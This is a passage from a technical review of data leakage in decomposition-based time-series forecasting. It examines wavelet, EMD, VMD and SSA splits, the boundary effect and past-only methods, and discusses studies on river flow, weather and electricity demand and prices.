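*Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (Nikseresht, 2025) proves that the components of the empirical wavelet transform are two-sided whenever there are at least two of them and the transitions between their frequency bands are narrow enough. The transform makes each wave in the series stronger or weaker but doesn't shift it in time. A filter with this property has symmetric weights, $g(-j)=g(j)$, so the value three months ahead gets the same weight as the value three months ago. At least one weight other than $g(0)$ must be nonzero, because otherwise the filter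 would treat every frequency alike and separate nothing. The filter therefore uses at least one past value and, by symmetry, the future value at the same distance.

The same reasoning applies to VMD once its centre frequencies have settled, at least away from the ends of the series. It also leaks in a second way, because it finds these frequencies from the whole series.

A split made with the Haar wavelet can directly reveal a future value. In the split of the factory data, the level 1 detail for quarter 7 is −9, which is half the difference between the use in quarters 7 and 8. A forecaster who knows this detail and the 104 megawatt-hours used in quarter 7 can calculate that the use in quarter 8 will be $104+2\times9=122$ megawatt-hours.

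Singular spectrum analysis calculates each component's value for a month by averaging over all the windows that contain that month. With a 12-month window, the last of these ends 11 months later. The patterns fitted to the windows also come from the whole series.

EMD draws its upper curve from one peak to the next instead of using fixed weights. After the factory's peak of 115 in quarter 5, the curve over quarters 6 and 7 rises or falls depending on the height of the next peak, which has not yet occurred. The components for those quarters therefore contain information about that future peak.

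Using values from both sides of a point helps describe the past, because it keeps a centred average from lagging behind the trend as the trailing average of the factory data did. This is a fault only when someone treats the result as information that was available at the time. Du, Zhao and Lei (2017), in *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform*, warned hydrologists that components from these two methods contain future values and give falsely low errors. In electricity forecasting, *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) makes the same objection to splitting the whole series.

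### Splitting the training and test periods separately

Dividing the series into training and test periods before splitting each one separately keeps test data out of the training components, but the test components still contain future values. If months 101 to 120 form the test period, the three-point average for month 110 includes the value for month 111, so a forecast made at month 110 already uses the next month's value. The same is true of every forecast made from month 102 to month 119.

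Separate splitting also creates two extra ends in the middle of the data, where the components are less reliable. Zuo and colleagues reject the procedure because, they say, these end effects make the forecasts less accurate.

Another approach splits the training period once, as a whole, but in the test period uses only the data up to each forecast origin. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing a new fully stepwise decomposition-based sampling technique*, attribute this approach to Karthikeyan and Nagesh Kumar (2013) and cite later studies in which models built this way beat a model of the unsplit series in the training period but forecast poorly in the test period.

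The three-point average shows how this can happen. In the training period, a model can learn the rule $x_{t+1}=3m_t-x_t-x_{t-1}$, which is always right there. At a real origin $T$, the value $x_{T+1}$ is missing, so the forecaster has to put something in its place to calculate $m_T$. If the forecaster repeats the latest value, the average becomes $(x_{T-1}+2x_T)/3$, and the rule gives

$$\hat x_{T+1}=(x_{T-1}+2x_T)-x_T-x_{T-1}=x_T$$

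The model has turned into the no-change forecast. Any other guess for the missing value would also come back unchanged. For white noise with variance 1, the no-change forecast has an error variance of 2, twice that of always predicting the average. So leakage that stays inside the training period can ruin the model, even though it doesn't make the test result look too good.

A model that forecasts each component also needs component values as training targets. Zhang, Bao and colleagues point out that even procedures that compute every input from past data usually take these targets from a split of the whole series. In the three-point example, the target for the next step is $m_{t+1}$, which contains $x_{t+2}$. This leak is less serious than one through the inputs, because the model never receives the targets in the test period and the final score uses the actual series. But the last few training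 targets contain test data, and all of them include a part that nobody could forecast from the inputs.

### The boundary effect

The missing value in $m_T$ is a simple case of the boundary effect. Every two-sided method lacks data on one side at the end of a series and has to extend the series or use a lopsided calculation. The latest component values are therefore partly guesswork and change as new data arrive.

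The Wei River test described earlier showed this for VMD when one more month of flow became available. In a second test, Zuo and colleagues kept the data window the same length but moved it forward by one month. The two windows, months 1 to 791 and months 2 to 792, shared 790 months. The components again agreed closely in the middle and differed completely near the ends.

They then took a split of all 792 months as the reference and measured how far other component values differed from it. In the training period, which they had split as a whole, only the last few values had large errors. In the test period, they added one month at a time and kept only the newest value, so every value was at the end of the series when they computed it, and the errors were large throughout. A model trained mostly on values from the middle of a series then has to forecast entirely from values at the end, and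 may do so badly.

These errors largely cancel when the components are added up. If a split is exact and one component is 5 too high, the others must together be 5 too low. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the errors need not make a properly built model much less accurate. But this holds only if the model treats the affected components alike, and separate component models generally don't. The earlier example with two autoregressions showed how much this can increase the forecast error.

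The effect also appears in other fields. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* applies the empirical wavelet transform to India's summer rainfall since 1871. The paper plots one component from splits that end in 1901, 1902 and 1903, and each extra year visibly changes the values for earlier years. Wang and Wu (2016), in *On practical challenges of decomposition-based hybrid forecasting algorithms*, applied EMD to wind speed and solar radiation and found that after a few new measurements, the components could differ significantly from the ones used to train the model.

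Splitting the whole series avoids the boundary effect almost everywhere, but only by using data that a forecaster would not have, so real forecasts cannot benefit from those clean components. The next section covers methods that reduce the boundary effect without using future data.

### Testing the same models with and without future data

The clearest way to measure leakage is to run the same models twice, changing only the data that go into the split. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2015 at two sites on the Yangtze. They combined three splitting methods (wavelets, EMD and singular spectrum analysis) with a linear autoregressive moving-average model and a neural network. The split included flows from the test period in what they called the hindcast, but only earlier flows in the forecast experiment.

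All six hybrids did better than the plain models in the hindcast and worse in the real forecast, so leakage had reversed the ranking. According to Zuo and colleagues, the 2015 study concluded that such models may not be suitable for practical river forecasting. The study covered only two sites on one river, which is too little evidence to generalise to other series, but later studies of river flow raised similar objections to wavelets, EMD and EEMD. The section on oil covers a comparable test of EEMD on oil prices.

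Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, ran a larger comparison. They used six series:

- wave height off the American east coast, every 30 minutes
- wind speed off the same coast, every hour
- humidity at a German power plant, every 15 minutes
- solar radiation in southern Spain, every day
- simulated air pressure on the American west coast, every 15 minutes
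- simulated air temperature at the same place, every 15 minutes

The series ranged in length from 9,952 to 228,526 values. Jiang and colleagues trained on the first 75% of each series and tested on the rest, forecasting each value from the previous 12. They gave an LSTM either the series alone or the series together with its components from EMD, a discrete wavelet transform or singular spectrum analysis. In the leaked version, they took the test components from a split of the whole series. In the past-only version, they split the data again for each forecast, using only values up to the forecast origin. They trained every model five times.

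The table shows how much the components changed the LSTM's RMSE, calculated here from the paper's mean squared errors. The plain LSTM's printed error for wave height is evidently a misprint, so the first row uses the value implied by its $R^2$, the share of variance the forecast explains.

| Series | EMD, leaked | EMD, past-only | Wavelet, leaked | Wavelet, past-only | SSA, leaked | SSA, past-only |
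|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave height | −54% | +24% | −71% | +9% | −91% | +11% |
| Wind speed | −54% | +13% | −71% | +8% | −95% | +9% |
| Humidity | −72% | +3% | −90% | +2% | −97% | +6% |
| Solar radiation | −38% | +5% | −69% | +9% | −92% | +12% |
| Air pressure | −55% | +26% | −62% | +9% | −91% | +3% |
| Air temperature | −51% | +20% | −60% | +13% | −88% | +13% |

Forecasting the components reduced the error in all 18 cases with leakage, but increased it in all 18 without leakage, by between 2% and 26%. Some of the results with leakage are clearly unrealistic. Singular spectrum analysis raised the $R^2$ for next-day solar radiation forecasts from 0.77 to 0.999, which would mean forecasting tomorrow's clouds almost perfectly from the last 12 days of radiation.

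The type of network made little difference to the pattern. Jiang and colleagues repeated the EMD test with a simple feed-forward network and with a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Leaked components cut the RMSE by 24% to 58% for the feed-forward network and by 22% to 61% for the transformer. Past-only components made both networks worse on every series.

The results also cast doubt on the many papers that compare splitting methods with each other. With leakage, singular spectrum analysis ranked first, the wavelet transform second and EMD last on all six series. Without leakage, that order disappeared, and singular spectrum analysis was the worst of the three for humidity and solar radiation. A comparison made with leakage can therefore favor the method that reveals the most about the next value. *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable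 Time Series Forecasting* (Safari, Price and Chung, 2020) reports that papers on electricity demand and renewable power concentrate on comparing splitting methods and rarely examine the boundary effect.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that singular spectrum analysis leaks more than EMD because it uses the frequencies of the whole series, while EMD depends mainly on nearby peaks and troughs. Another, simpler reason may be that a network can learn to undo wavelets and singular spectrum analysis more easily. Both compute weighted sums, which the network can undo with another weighted sum, as in the three-point example. The link between an EMD component and the next value changes from moment to moment and is harder to learn.

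They also added the EMD components one at a time. The fastest one lowered the leaked error most, and the slow ones barely changed it. This makes sense because the next value makes up a third of a three-point average but only 4% of a 25-point average. A paper that reports surprisingly good forecasts of the fastest component therefore deserves particular suspicion.

### What the past-only results leave open

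The LSTM in these tests received the components as extra inputs and forecast the series directly. The past-only columns therefore don't show how well it would have worked to forecast each component with a separate model and add up the forecasts.

In a supplementary test, evidently with leakage, Jiang and colleagues used a separate model for each EMD component. The errors they list for this design are 44% to 69% lower than the plain LSTM's on five series and 3% lower on air pressure. So leakage lowers the errors of separate models too, as the white-noise calculation suggests. But there is no past-only result to compare with these figures.

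According to the paper, the training components came from a single split of the whole training period, even for the past-only tests. Like the model that learned the three-point rule, the networks could therefore learn to rely on future values during training that were not available in the test.

The errors are consistent with this. The plain LSTM beat the no-change forecast on all six series, while the LSTM with past-only EMD components did worse than the no-change forecast on five. Inputs that were only uninformative would probably not have made the forecasts this much worse. A network trained on past-only components might have matched or beaten the plain LSTM.

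The leaked columns of the table are strong evidence that future data can produce very large gains, because the same networks lost those gains when the test components changed. The past-only columns are weaker evidence that splitting is useless, because they cover one-step forecasts of weather and waves, with one way of using the components and a training procedure that put the split models at a disadvantage.

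### How common the fault is

No one seems to have counted how many papers split the whole series, but specialists in several fields describe it as normal practice. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) reviewed wind power models in *Decomposition-based wind power forecasting models and their boundary issue* and concluded that existing studies "usually" use future data in the split. *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* reaches a similar conclusion about most forecasting work that uses these techniques, as does the review of financial forecasting mentioned in the first section about price models. The Indian rainfall paper lists 15 examples from various disciplines. These impressions and collected examples cannot support a percentage, but they agree with each other and come from people who know the literature.

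Readers can sometimes detect the fault in a paper's charts. Jiang and colleagues describe a study of monthly rainfall whose components all had 660 values, with the first 495 used for training and the last 165 for testing, so the components must have come from a split of all 660 months. A study of wave height and another that split a series of 1,000 values into seven components showed the same signs. Learning curves can also show the fault. In the leaked tests, the test error was very close to the training error and sometimes lower, which is unusual for a large network.

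General guides to forecasting now warn against this practice. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) write that decomposing, smoothing or normalising a whole series before dividing it into training and test data is a form of leakage. They advise basing these steps on the training data alone and, where necessary, repeating them for each input window, although this can take a lot of computing time.

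Share prices, wind speed and wind power often behave almost like a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable change. For such series, better models often improve on the no-change forecast by only a few percent. An 80% or 90% reduction in one-step-ahead error is therefore a reason to check how the researchers computed the components.

That is difficult for an outsider to check. In a rolling-origin test, the test data from one round are legitimately used for training in the next, so Hewamalage and colleagues note that separating the training and testing code is often impractical. Forecasting competitions avoid the problem by withholding the test data until the forecasts are submitted. In an ordinary paper, the researchers have the whole series from the start, and a reader without the code has to rely on their description of when they split it.

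## Splitting with past data only

A forecaster who splits only the data available at the forecast origin avoids leakage, but the boundary effect then distorts the newest component values. Researchers have tried both to reduce this distortion and to train models that forecast well despite it.

### Splitting again at every origin

The most direct method splits the whole series from scratch whenever a new observation arrives. At origin $T$, the forecaster splits $x_1,\dots,x_T$, gives the newest component values to the models and adds up their forecasts.

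If the models stay fixed, this requires one split per origin. Retraining them at each origin takes far more computation. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* describes an earlier study of Indian summer rainfall in which Johny and colleagues built new neural networks after each added year. With 40 origins and six components, that would mean training 240 networks.

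Repeated splitting also makes it uncertain what each component represents. In EMD, one new turning point can produce an extra fast component, so a movement that used to be in component 3 ends up in component 4. The model for component 3 then receives a faster series than the one it learned to forecast.

VMD keeps the number of components fixed, but their centre frequencies can move. In the earlier example with centres at 0.1 and 0.3 cycles per time step, 90% of a wave at 0.15 went to the slower component. If new data shift the lower centre to 0.05, that share falls to 69%, even though the wave hasn't changed. A forecaster can limit such jumps by starting each VMD run from the previous centres, or by choosing frequency bands from the training data and keeping them fixed. With fixed bands, each component always covers the same frequencies, but the bands can't follow a cycle that speeds up or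 slows down.

### Why clean training data can mislead a model

A model trained on a single split of the training period learns from clean component values but has to forecast from distorted ones, as the previous section described.

Suppose a component has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between successive values. A linear model trained on clean values multiplies the latest one by 0.9, with an error variance of $1-0.9^2=0.19$. In real use, the latest value also contains a boundary error. If this error has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to the component, multiplying the distorted value by $b$ gives an error variance of

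$$1-1.8\,b+1.5\,b^2$$

With $b=0.9$ this is 0.595, three times the value estimated from the training data. The best choice is $b=0.6$, which gives 0.46. A model trained on distorted values would learn $b=0.6$, so it would recover only some of the lost accuracy.

The distortion can be large. In *Comments for hess-2019-565*, a note posted during the journal's review of the Wei River study, Zuo (2020) shows that errors in the first VMD component stay within roughly 30 million cubic metres a month in the training period but reach about 400 million in the later period. Zuo compares the problem to training a program to recognise cats in professional photographs and then using it on phone pictures.

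The hydrologist John Quilty, who reviewed the study, suggested using a Kalman filter to update the model as each new month changes the components. The filter adjusts the model's parameters a little after each observation, which avoids full retraining. *Reply to John Quilty* describes the idea as promising but unnecessary for the study's method.

### Training on the values available at the time

A forecaster can remove the mismatch by treating every training day as a forecast origin. In their 2023 study of water levels, Zhang and colleagues describe a stepwise procedure that Fang and colleagues introduced in 2019. With seven days of input, it works as follows:

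1. Split days 1 to 7 and use all seven values of each component as the first input.
2. Add day 8, split days 1 to 8, and use the last seven values of each component as the next input.
3. Continue to the end of the data, then divide the inputs into training and test sets.

Fang and colleagues still took the component targets from a split of the whole series. For an input that ends on day $t$, Zhang and colleagues instead split days 1 to $t+1$ and took each component's newest value as its target. The target therefore uses no data from after day $t+1$.

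They tested both versions on 3,653 daily water levels from three stations in China's Anhui province. They trained a separate XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, for each component and then summed the forecasts. The table shows the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency for the last two years.

| Station | No split | SSA, stepwise inputs only | SSA, stepwise inputs and targets | VMD, stepwise inputs only | VMD, stepwise inputs and targets |
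|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guoyang | 0.909 | 0.894 | 0.923 | 0.859 | 0.914 |
| Chaohu | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.726 | 0.935 |
| Taoxi | above 0.808 | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.755 | 0.808 |

Stepwise targets improved the forecasts in all six comparisons. At Guoyang and Chaohu they also made the split models better than the unsplit one, and at Chaohu the VMD version cut the RMSE by 37%. At Taoxi, where the water level fluctuated most, the unsplit model remained best.

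The VMD gains are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues tried 270 combinations of $K$ and $\alpha$ and picked the one with the best score in the same two years. The SSA gains are more convincing, because SSA beat the unsplit model at both Guoyang and Chaohu with all nine numbers of components they tried. But the unsplit model received only seven days of data, while the components drew on the whole history, so more lags might have closed the gap.

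Stepwise splitting takes a lot of computation. Each combination of settings needs 3,647 splits, so the VMD search took nearly a million runs per station. The earliest splits also cover too few days to give meaningful components. Zuo and colleagues had strongly advised against stepwise training in their 2020 paper because it is laborious and puts large errors into the training data. The Anhui results suggest that training on these errors can help if the model will face similar ones in use.

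The moving-fronts method splits the series again each time a value is added and keeps only the newest value of each component. For Indian rainfall, it starts with the years 1871 to 1901 and adds one year at a time until 2022. The kept values form nine series that later data never change. This takes 122 splits, but the forecaster can then train one network on them in the usual way.

The paper scores its forecasts as 1 minus the squared ratio of the RMSE to the standard deviation of the rainfall. For 2000 to 2022, the score was 0.90, or 0.95 with retraining every year. These scores are hard to believe, because the paper also reports almost no correlation between one year's rainfall and the next. They also don't match the paper's RMSE of 4.49 millimetres and standard deviation of 83.16, which would give a score of 0.997. Each row of the paper's data matrix holds the nine recorded values for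 a year, which add up to that year's rainfall. If the network's input included the target year's row, it could have got the rainfall just by adding those values.

Recording the newest values also adds no information. For the three-point average with the latest value repeated, the recorded value is $(x_{T-1}+2x_T)/3$, which is just an average of past data. A regression trained on such values correctly finds no predictive relationship in white noise, and its error variance is 1 instead of the 2 that resulted from clean training. Training on the recorded values therefore removes the extra error, but the forecast is no better than one made without a split.

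### Splitting only the input window

A forecaster can split only the window of values that the model receives, such as the last 168 hours of electricity demand, instead of the whole history. The same procedure produces the training and test inputs, so they contain the same kind of distortion. Each window needs its own split, but the forecaster can split the training windows once and store the results. VMDNet, discussed in the section on electricity, uses this approach.

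Short windows limit which components a split can separate. As a rule of thumb, separating two cycles whose frequencies differ by $1/n$ takes a window of $n$ steps. Distinguishing a weekly cycle from a trend therefore takes about a week of hourly data. In a 24-hour window, the weekly cycle looks like a gentle slope.

The boundary effect also distorts a larger share of a short window. If it distorts ten values at each end, it affects 20 of the 24 values in a one-day window but only 20 of 1,000 in a long series. Longer windows help, but they give the model more inputs and go further back to times when the series may have behaved differently.

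### Extending the series before splitting it

The forecaster can also reduce the boundary effect by extending the series past the origin before splitting it. The forecaster predicts the next few values with a simple model, appends them to the series, splits the extended series and discards everything after the origin. This requires one extra forecast per origin.

In the factory example, the centred average for quarter 8 needs the values for quarters 9 and 10. Adding the past year's growth of 8 to the same quarters a year earlier gives provisional values of 123 and 119. The trend is then

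$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12\cdot111+104+122+123+\tfrac12\cdot119\right)=116$$

which is exactly on the straight line. A common alternative reflects the series about its last value, so that quarters 9 and 10 become copies of quarters 7 and 6. That gives a trend of only 110.25. With the actual values of 126 and 117, the trend turns out to be 116.5, so the provisional forecast was much the better way to fill the gap.

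Each provisional value has the same weight in the component as the actual value it replaces. Here the provisional values were 3 too low and 2 too high, which made the trend $\tfrac14\cdot3-\tfrac18\cdot2=0.5$ too low. An extension is therefore only as good as the simple forecast that supplies its values. If that forecast is accurate, it is also a strong baseline for the finished method, and a paper should report its accuracy alone.

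According to Zuo and colleagues, the 2015 Yangtze study described earlier also examined several extensions and suggested that a well-designed one could improve forecasts. *Adjusting wavelet‐based multiresolution analysis boundary conditions for long‐term streamflow forecasting* (Maslova, Ticlavilca and McKee, 2016) addresses the same problem for wavelets, in a model that forecasts river flow 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead.

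### One-sided wavelets

Quilty and Adamowski (2018), in *Addressing the incorrect usage of wavelet-based hydrological and water resources forecasting models*, use wavelet transforms that need only current and past values. With the Haar wavelet, two levels of smoothing are

$$a_{1,t}=\frac{x_t+x_{t-1}}{2}\qquad a_{2,t}=\frac{a_{1,t}+a_{1,t-2}}{2}$$

so $a_{2,t}$ is the average of the latest four values. The components are $x_t-a_{1,t}$, $a_{1,t}-a_{2,t}$ and $a_{2,t}$, which add up to $x_t$. For the factory's eighth quarter they are 9, 0 and 113. They stay the same when the ninth quarter arrives, whereas in the ordinary Haar transform the fastest component for quarter 8 changed from 9 to −2.

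The missing data are now at the start of the series, where the filter reaches back to before the records began. The forecaster removes the affected values. For a filter of length $J$ and $L$ levels, the total width is

$$w=(2^L-1)(J-1)+1$$

Strictly, only the first $w-1$ values are incomplete, but Zuo and colleagues count $w$. The width grows quickly with the number of levels:

| Wavelet | Filter length | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
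|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haar | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Symlet 4 | 8 | 8 | 22 | 50 | 106 |
| Daubechies 10 | 20 | 20 | 58 | 134 | 286 |

Four levels of Daubechies 10 remove 286 of the 792 months of Wei River data, or 36%. All of the removed months come from the training period, which shrinks from 552 months to 266. Six levels would need 1,198 months, more than the entire record.

One-sided smoothing also lags behind the trend, as the trailing average of the factory data does. A linear model could do just as well with enough lags of the original series, so any extra gain has to come from easier training or a nonlinear model.

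*An ensemble wavelet-based stochastic data-driven framework* (Quilty, 2018) combined many wavelet models to forecast daily water demand in Montreal. The combination beat many benchmarks at several horizons and did especially well during a heatwave in July 2010. But it also averaged over different models and selected its inputs in a new way, so the result doesn't show how much the wavelets contributed.

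### The Wei River experiments

Zuo and colleagues tested several past-only methods on monthly flow from January 1953 to December 2018 at three Wei River stations, Huaxian, Xianyang and Zhangjiashan. They trained the models on the 552 months through 1998, chose among them using the next 120 months and tested on the last 120.

They split the first 552 months once, then added the later months one at a time, splitting the extended series again after each addition. A single support vector regression forecast the flow directly from the lagged values of all components. To prepare the model for boundary errors, they mixed the inputs from 1999 to 2008 into the training data in random order.

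The first of four experiments compared two ways of building the later inputs for one-month-ahead forecasts. One recorded only the newest component values after each split, as in the moving-fronts method. The other took all the lags from a single split of the extended series. Without mixing, the single-split approach clearly raised the average test score for every method except EEMD. Adding the mixing step raised these scores further, but it lowered the average score when the inputs were recorded values.

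Leakage is a more likely explanation than Zuo and colleagues' conclusion that a single split reduces the harm from boundary effects. Each split seems to include the month to be forecast. Zuo's diagram of the method supports this, because it pairs the flow in the last month of the extended series with component values from one or more months earlier. The recorded newest values don't have this problem, so the experiment may have compared inputs with and without future data. They also report that inputs from a single split correlate more strongly with the target, which leakage would cause.

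In the second experiment, Zuo and colleagues compared this single model with a separate model for each component. The single model gave better one-month forecasts with VMD and SSA, while separate models did better with the ordinary wavelet transform and EEMD. Separate models took much longer to train, and the time rose with the number of components. They set $\tau$ to zero in VMD, so its components left out part of the flow. A single model trained on the actual flow can make up for the missing part, and they give this as one reason it did better with VMD.

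The third experiment tested whether the single model had too many inputs. The researchers used principal component analysis, which replaces correlated inputs with a smaller number of uncorrelated ones, to cut the number of inputs by up to 16. This generally made the EEMD and SSA forecasts worse. It helped slightly with wavelets, and with VMD as long as they cut fewer than eight. They decided to keep all the inputs.

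The final experiment compared the splitting methods at longer horizons and added models that forecast the unsplit series. The table shows how far each method's average Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was above or below that of ARIMA one month ahead.

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMD | +139% | +135% | +134% | +132% |
| SSA | +136% | +103% | +101% | +104% |
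| Ordinary wavelets | +134% | +2% | −71% | −93% |
| EEMD | −48% | −55% | −88% | −125% |
| One-sided wavelets | −51% | −90% | −79% | −84% |

ARIMA beat the other three models that forecast the unsplit series: support vector regression, a simple neural network and an LSTM. Only VMD had an average efficiency above 0.8 at every station and horizon. Efficiency can't exceed 1, so these percentages put ARIMA's score between about 0.34 and 0.42. EEMD's −125% means its seven-month forecasts were worse than always predicting the average flow.

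The one-sided wavelets did worse than ARIMA at every horizon. Zuo and colleagues blame this partly on the data the method removes. But the setting they chose by tuning, the Haar wavelet with four levels, removes only 16 of the 792 months. These wavelets were also the only split in the table that could not leak future data, which may be a bigger reason for the gap between them and VMD. EEMD did poorly even though its inputs seem to have leaked in the same way as VMD's, perhaps because the leaked information is harder for a model to extract from EMD-type components.

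When Quilty reviewed the first version, he wrote that it was "very difficult" to see how mixing the data could produce such high test scores, and asked for the code. The authors published their code and data, and added ARIMA and the one-sided wavelets to the comparison at his suggestion. The journal accepted the paper after a second round of review. If the inputs did include the target month, the study shows that splitting again for every test month is not enough to prevent leakage.

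### A faster split for traffic data

*Robust Spatiotemporal Forecasting Using Adaptive Deep-Unfolded Variational Mode Decomposition* (Ahmad, Wesemann and colleagues, 2025) turns VMD into a neural network layer that runs its updates only once or twice and learns a separate bandwidth setting for each component. A second network forecasts traffic from the components.

The method was tested on a year of traffic counts from 6,902 road sensors in California. In San Diego, its forecasts for the next three hours had an average MAE of 1.38, compared with 12.23 for an earlier VMD model from the same group and 16.16 for the best model that didn't split the series.

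The paper states that training the layer does not leak future values into the forecasts, because the learned settings are global rather than specific to one sequence. But the layer splits windows of 35,040 steps, which cover all of 2019 at 15-minute intervals and appear to include the test period. Even if the settings leak nothing, the component values then depend on later traffic. An error 91% below that of the best unsplit model is consistent with this. Even the shortest window tested spans 45 days, while each forecast uses three hours of input, so nearly every input would have later data in the same window.

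The layer's speed could still help with past-only splitting. It cut the time for one split of all the sensors from 267 minutes to 99 seconds. If the last 20% of the year is the test period, splitting again at each of its 7,008 origins would take about eight days instead of three and a half years.

### Checking a methods section

A reader can use these checks to tell whether a paper split only past data:

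1. Find out when the split takes place. If the authors decompose the series and then divide the components into training and test sets, they have used future data.
2. Look for the last observation in the split behind each test input. For a forecast from origin $T$ to $T+h$, it must be $T$. Adding the test data one at a time does not guarantee this.
3. Count the splits. A test with 1,000 origins needs 1,000 splits, unless the filter is one-sided. A single chart of components that runs through the test period is a warning sign.
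4. Check which data the authors used to choose the number of components, the frequency bands and any smoothing or grouping. The test period should play no part in these choices.
5. Compare the training inputs with the test inputs. If the authors split the training period as a whole, the test may be free of leakage but unfair to the split model.
6. If the code is public, replace every value after one origin with random numbers and run the split again. The model's inputs for that origin should stay exactly the same.

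## Electricity demand and prices

Electricity demand has daily, weekly and yearly cycles, so it should be one of the easiest series to split usefully. In studies that split only past data, splitting reduced the RMSE of demand forecasts by about 3% to 4%. The MAE of some price forecasts fell by up to 16%, but part of that gain may come from averaging many forecasts.

### Early studies

*Day-ahead electricity price forecasting using the wavelet transform and ARIMA models* (Conejo, Plazas and colleagues, 2005) uses wavelets to split an "ill-behaved" price series into better-behaved ones, forecasts each with ARIMA, and combines the results into a price forecast for the next day. It splits historical prices before forecasting future values, as a past-only test requires. The boundary effect would still have distorted the newest component values.

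Later price studies also adopted their measure of error, which divides a week's MAE by that week's average price, so individual prices near zero don't inflate it as they do MAPE.

Tang and colleagues (2012) split China's nuclear energy consumption series with EEMD and reported lower forecast errors than those of several popular models. Their method splits the series before fitting the models, so leakage may have inflated the reported gain. The study also provides little information about the daily and weekly cycles of a power grid.

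### Demand half an hour ahead

*Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* tests a past-only split on 20 series of half-hourly demand from five Australian states in January, April, July and October 2020. At each step, the researchers applied the empirical wavelet transform to a rolling window of past demand. A neural network then forecast the next half-hour from the latest 48 values of the demand and of each component. The test period was the last 20% of each month, about six days.

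The network's hidden weights stay random, and only its output layers are trained. With several hidden layers, splitting lowered its RMSE in 18 of the 20 series, and the average reduction was 3%. The changes ranged from a 10% drop for South Australia in January to a 2% rise for the same state in October. With a single hidden layer, the average reduction was 5%, which fits the idea that splitting helps weaker models more.

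The choice of benchmark affects the reported improvement far more than the split does. For New South Wales in July, the no-change forecast had an RMSE of 295 megawatts, while the network had an RMSE of 100 without the split and 94 with it. A paper that compared only the no-change forecast and the network with the split could report a 68% reduction in RMSE, although the split accounts for only 3% of that reduction.

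The paper's own statistical test showed no significant difference between the deep networks with and without a split, but that test ranks 15 models at once and can miss small, consistent differences. A sign test on 18 wins out of 20 gives a p-value of 0.0004, which is somewhat too low because demand in neighbouring states tends to move together. The split network may also have had an unfair advantage, since its components could draw on demand from before the 48 values the other network received.

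Another model in the comparison extended the series with a simple forecast before splitting it. It had the lowest RMSE on four series but did worse than the no-change forecast on five. The model also differed in other ways, so the extension may not have caused the poor results. Still, avoiding leakage doesn't make a split model reliable.

### Demand up to two weeks ahead

Feng and colleagues tested VMDNet on hourly demand in Poland, New England and New South Wales from January 2021 to June 2024. The model used the latest 336 hours to forecast the next 96, 192 or 336 hours. It applied VMD to each input window alone, so the decomposition used only past data. Compared with six recent forecasting models, VMDNet had the lowest error in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and horizon, and the second-lowest in the other.

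Some of these wins are narrow. For Poland at 192 hours, VMDNet's mean squared error was 0.217, against 0.222 for TimesNet, a network that looks for repeating periods in the data. The standard deviations over five training runs were 0.015 and 0.035, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The test of VMDNet without VMD, described earlier, measures the effect of splitting more directly. For Polish demand 336 hours ahead, the mean squared error was 0.231 with VMD and 0.249 without it, so splitting reduced the RMSE by 3.7%, close to the Australian average. The difference is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to come from random variation between training runs.

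But the version without VMD also lost the separate branches, which made the network smaller. Giving every branch the unsplit series would have shown how much of the gain came from the split. The branches matter. When Feng and colleagues kept VMD but removed both the branches and the information about each component's centre frequency, the error rose to 0.287, 15% higher than in the version without VMD.

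Splitting each window again with VMD took only 1.7 milliseconds per forecast, so computing time is not a good reason to split the whole series once instead.

### The slow component of prices

In a day-ahead market, an auction sets the prices for all 24 hours of the next day. A forecaster working in the morning therefore knows every price up to midnight and has to forecast the 24 that follow. The usual regression for each hour uses the day of the week, a demand forecast and the prices at the same hour one, two and seven days earlier. These inputs cover the daily and weekly cycles but not the slower movements caused by fuel costs, economic growth and long-term weather.

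Nowotarski and Weron (2016), in *On the importance of the long-term seasonal component*, challenged the common belief that modelling slow price movements adds only complexity. They split the logarithm of the price into a slow component and a remainder that keeps the daily and weekly cycles. They forecast the remainder with the usual regression and the slow component by repeating its last 24 hourly values for the next day, then added the two forecasts.

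A simplified regression with one lag shows why this might help. Let $p_d$ be today's price at some hour, $\mu$ the average price in the training data and $T_d$ the current slow level. The forecasts without and with a split are

$$\hat p_{d+1}=\mu+\phi\,(p_d-\mu)\qquad\qquad \hat p_{d+1}=T_d+\phi\,(p_d-T_d)$$

Suppose $\phi$ is 0.6, the average over the past year was €50, the slow level is now €80 and today's price is €100. The unsplit model forecasts €80 because it pulls the price back towards the year's average, while the split model forecasts €92 because it pulls the price towards the slow level. An unsplit regression could also forecast €92 if it had the slow level as an extra input, with coefficients of 0.6 on the price and 0.4 on the level.

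They obtained the slow component with wavelets or with the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which economists use to find the trend in national output. This filter chooses the values $T_t$ that minimise

$$\sum_t(p_t-T_t)^2+\lambda\sum_t\big[(T_{t+1}-T_t)-(T_t-T_{t-1})\big]^2$$

The first sum penalises distance from the data, and the second penalises changes in slope. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother component.

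*Advances in forecasting of wholesale electricity prices* (Weron, 2016) gives the full results for two years of American prices from a forecasting competition and two years of prices from the Nordic market Nord Pool. The results cover 18 degrees of smoothing, with time scales from about a day to almost two years. The table shows the weekly-scaled error in percent. The "weekday" regression also lets some coefficients differ between days.

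| Market | Regression | No split | Best split | Worst split | Splits that beat no split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | Standard | 11.23 | 11.11 | 13.69 | 2 of 18 |
| American | Weekday | 11.25 | 10.90 | 13.65 | 5 of 18 |
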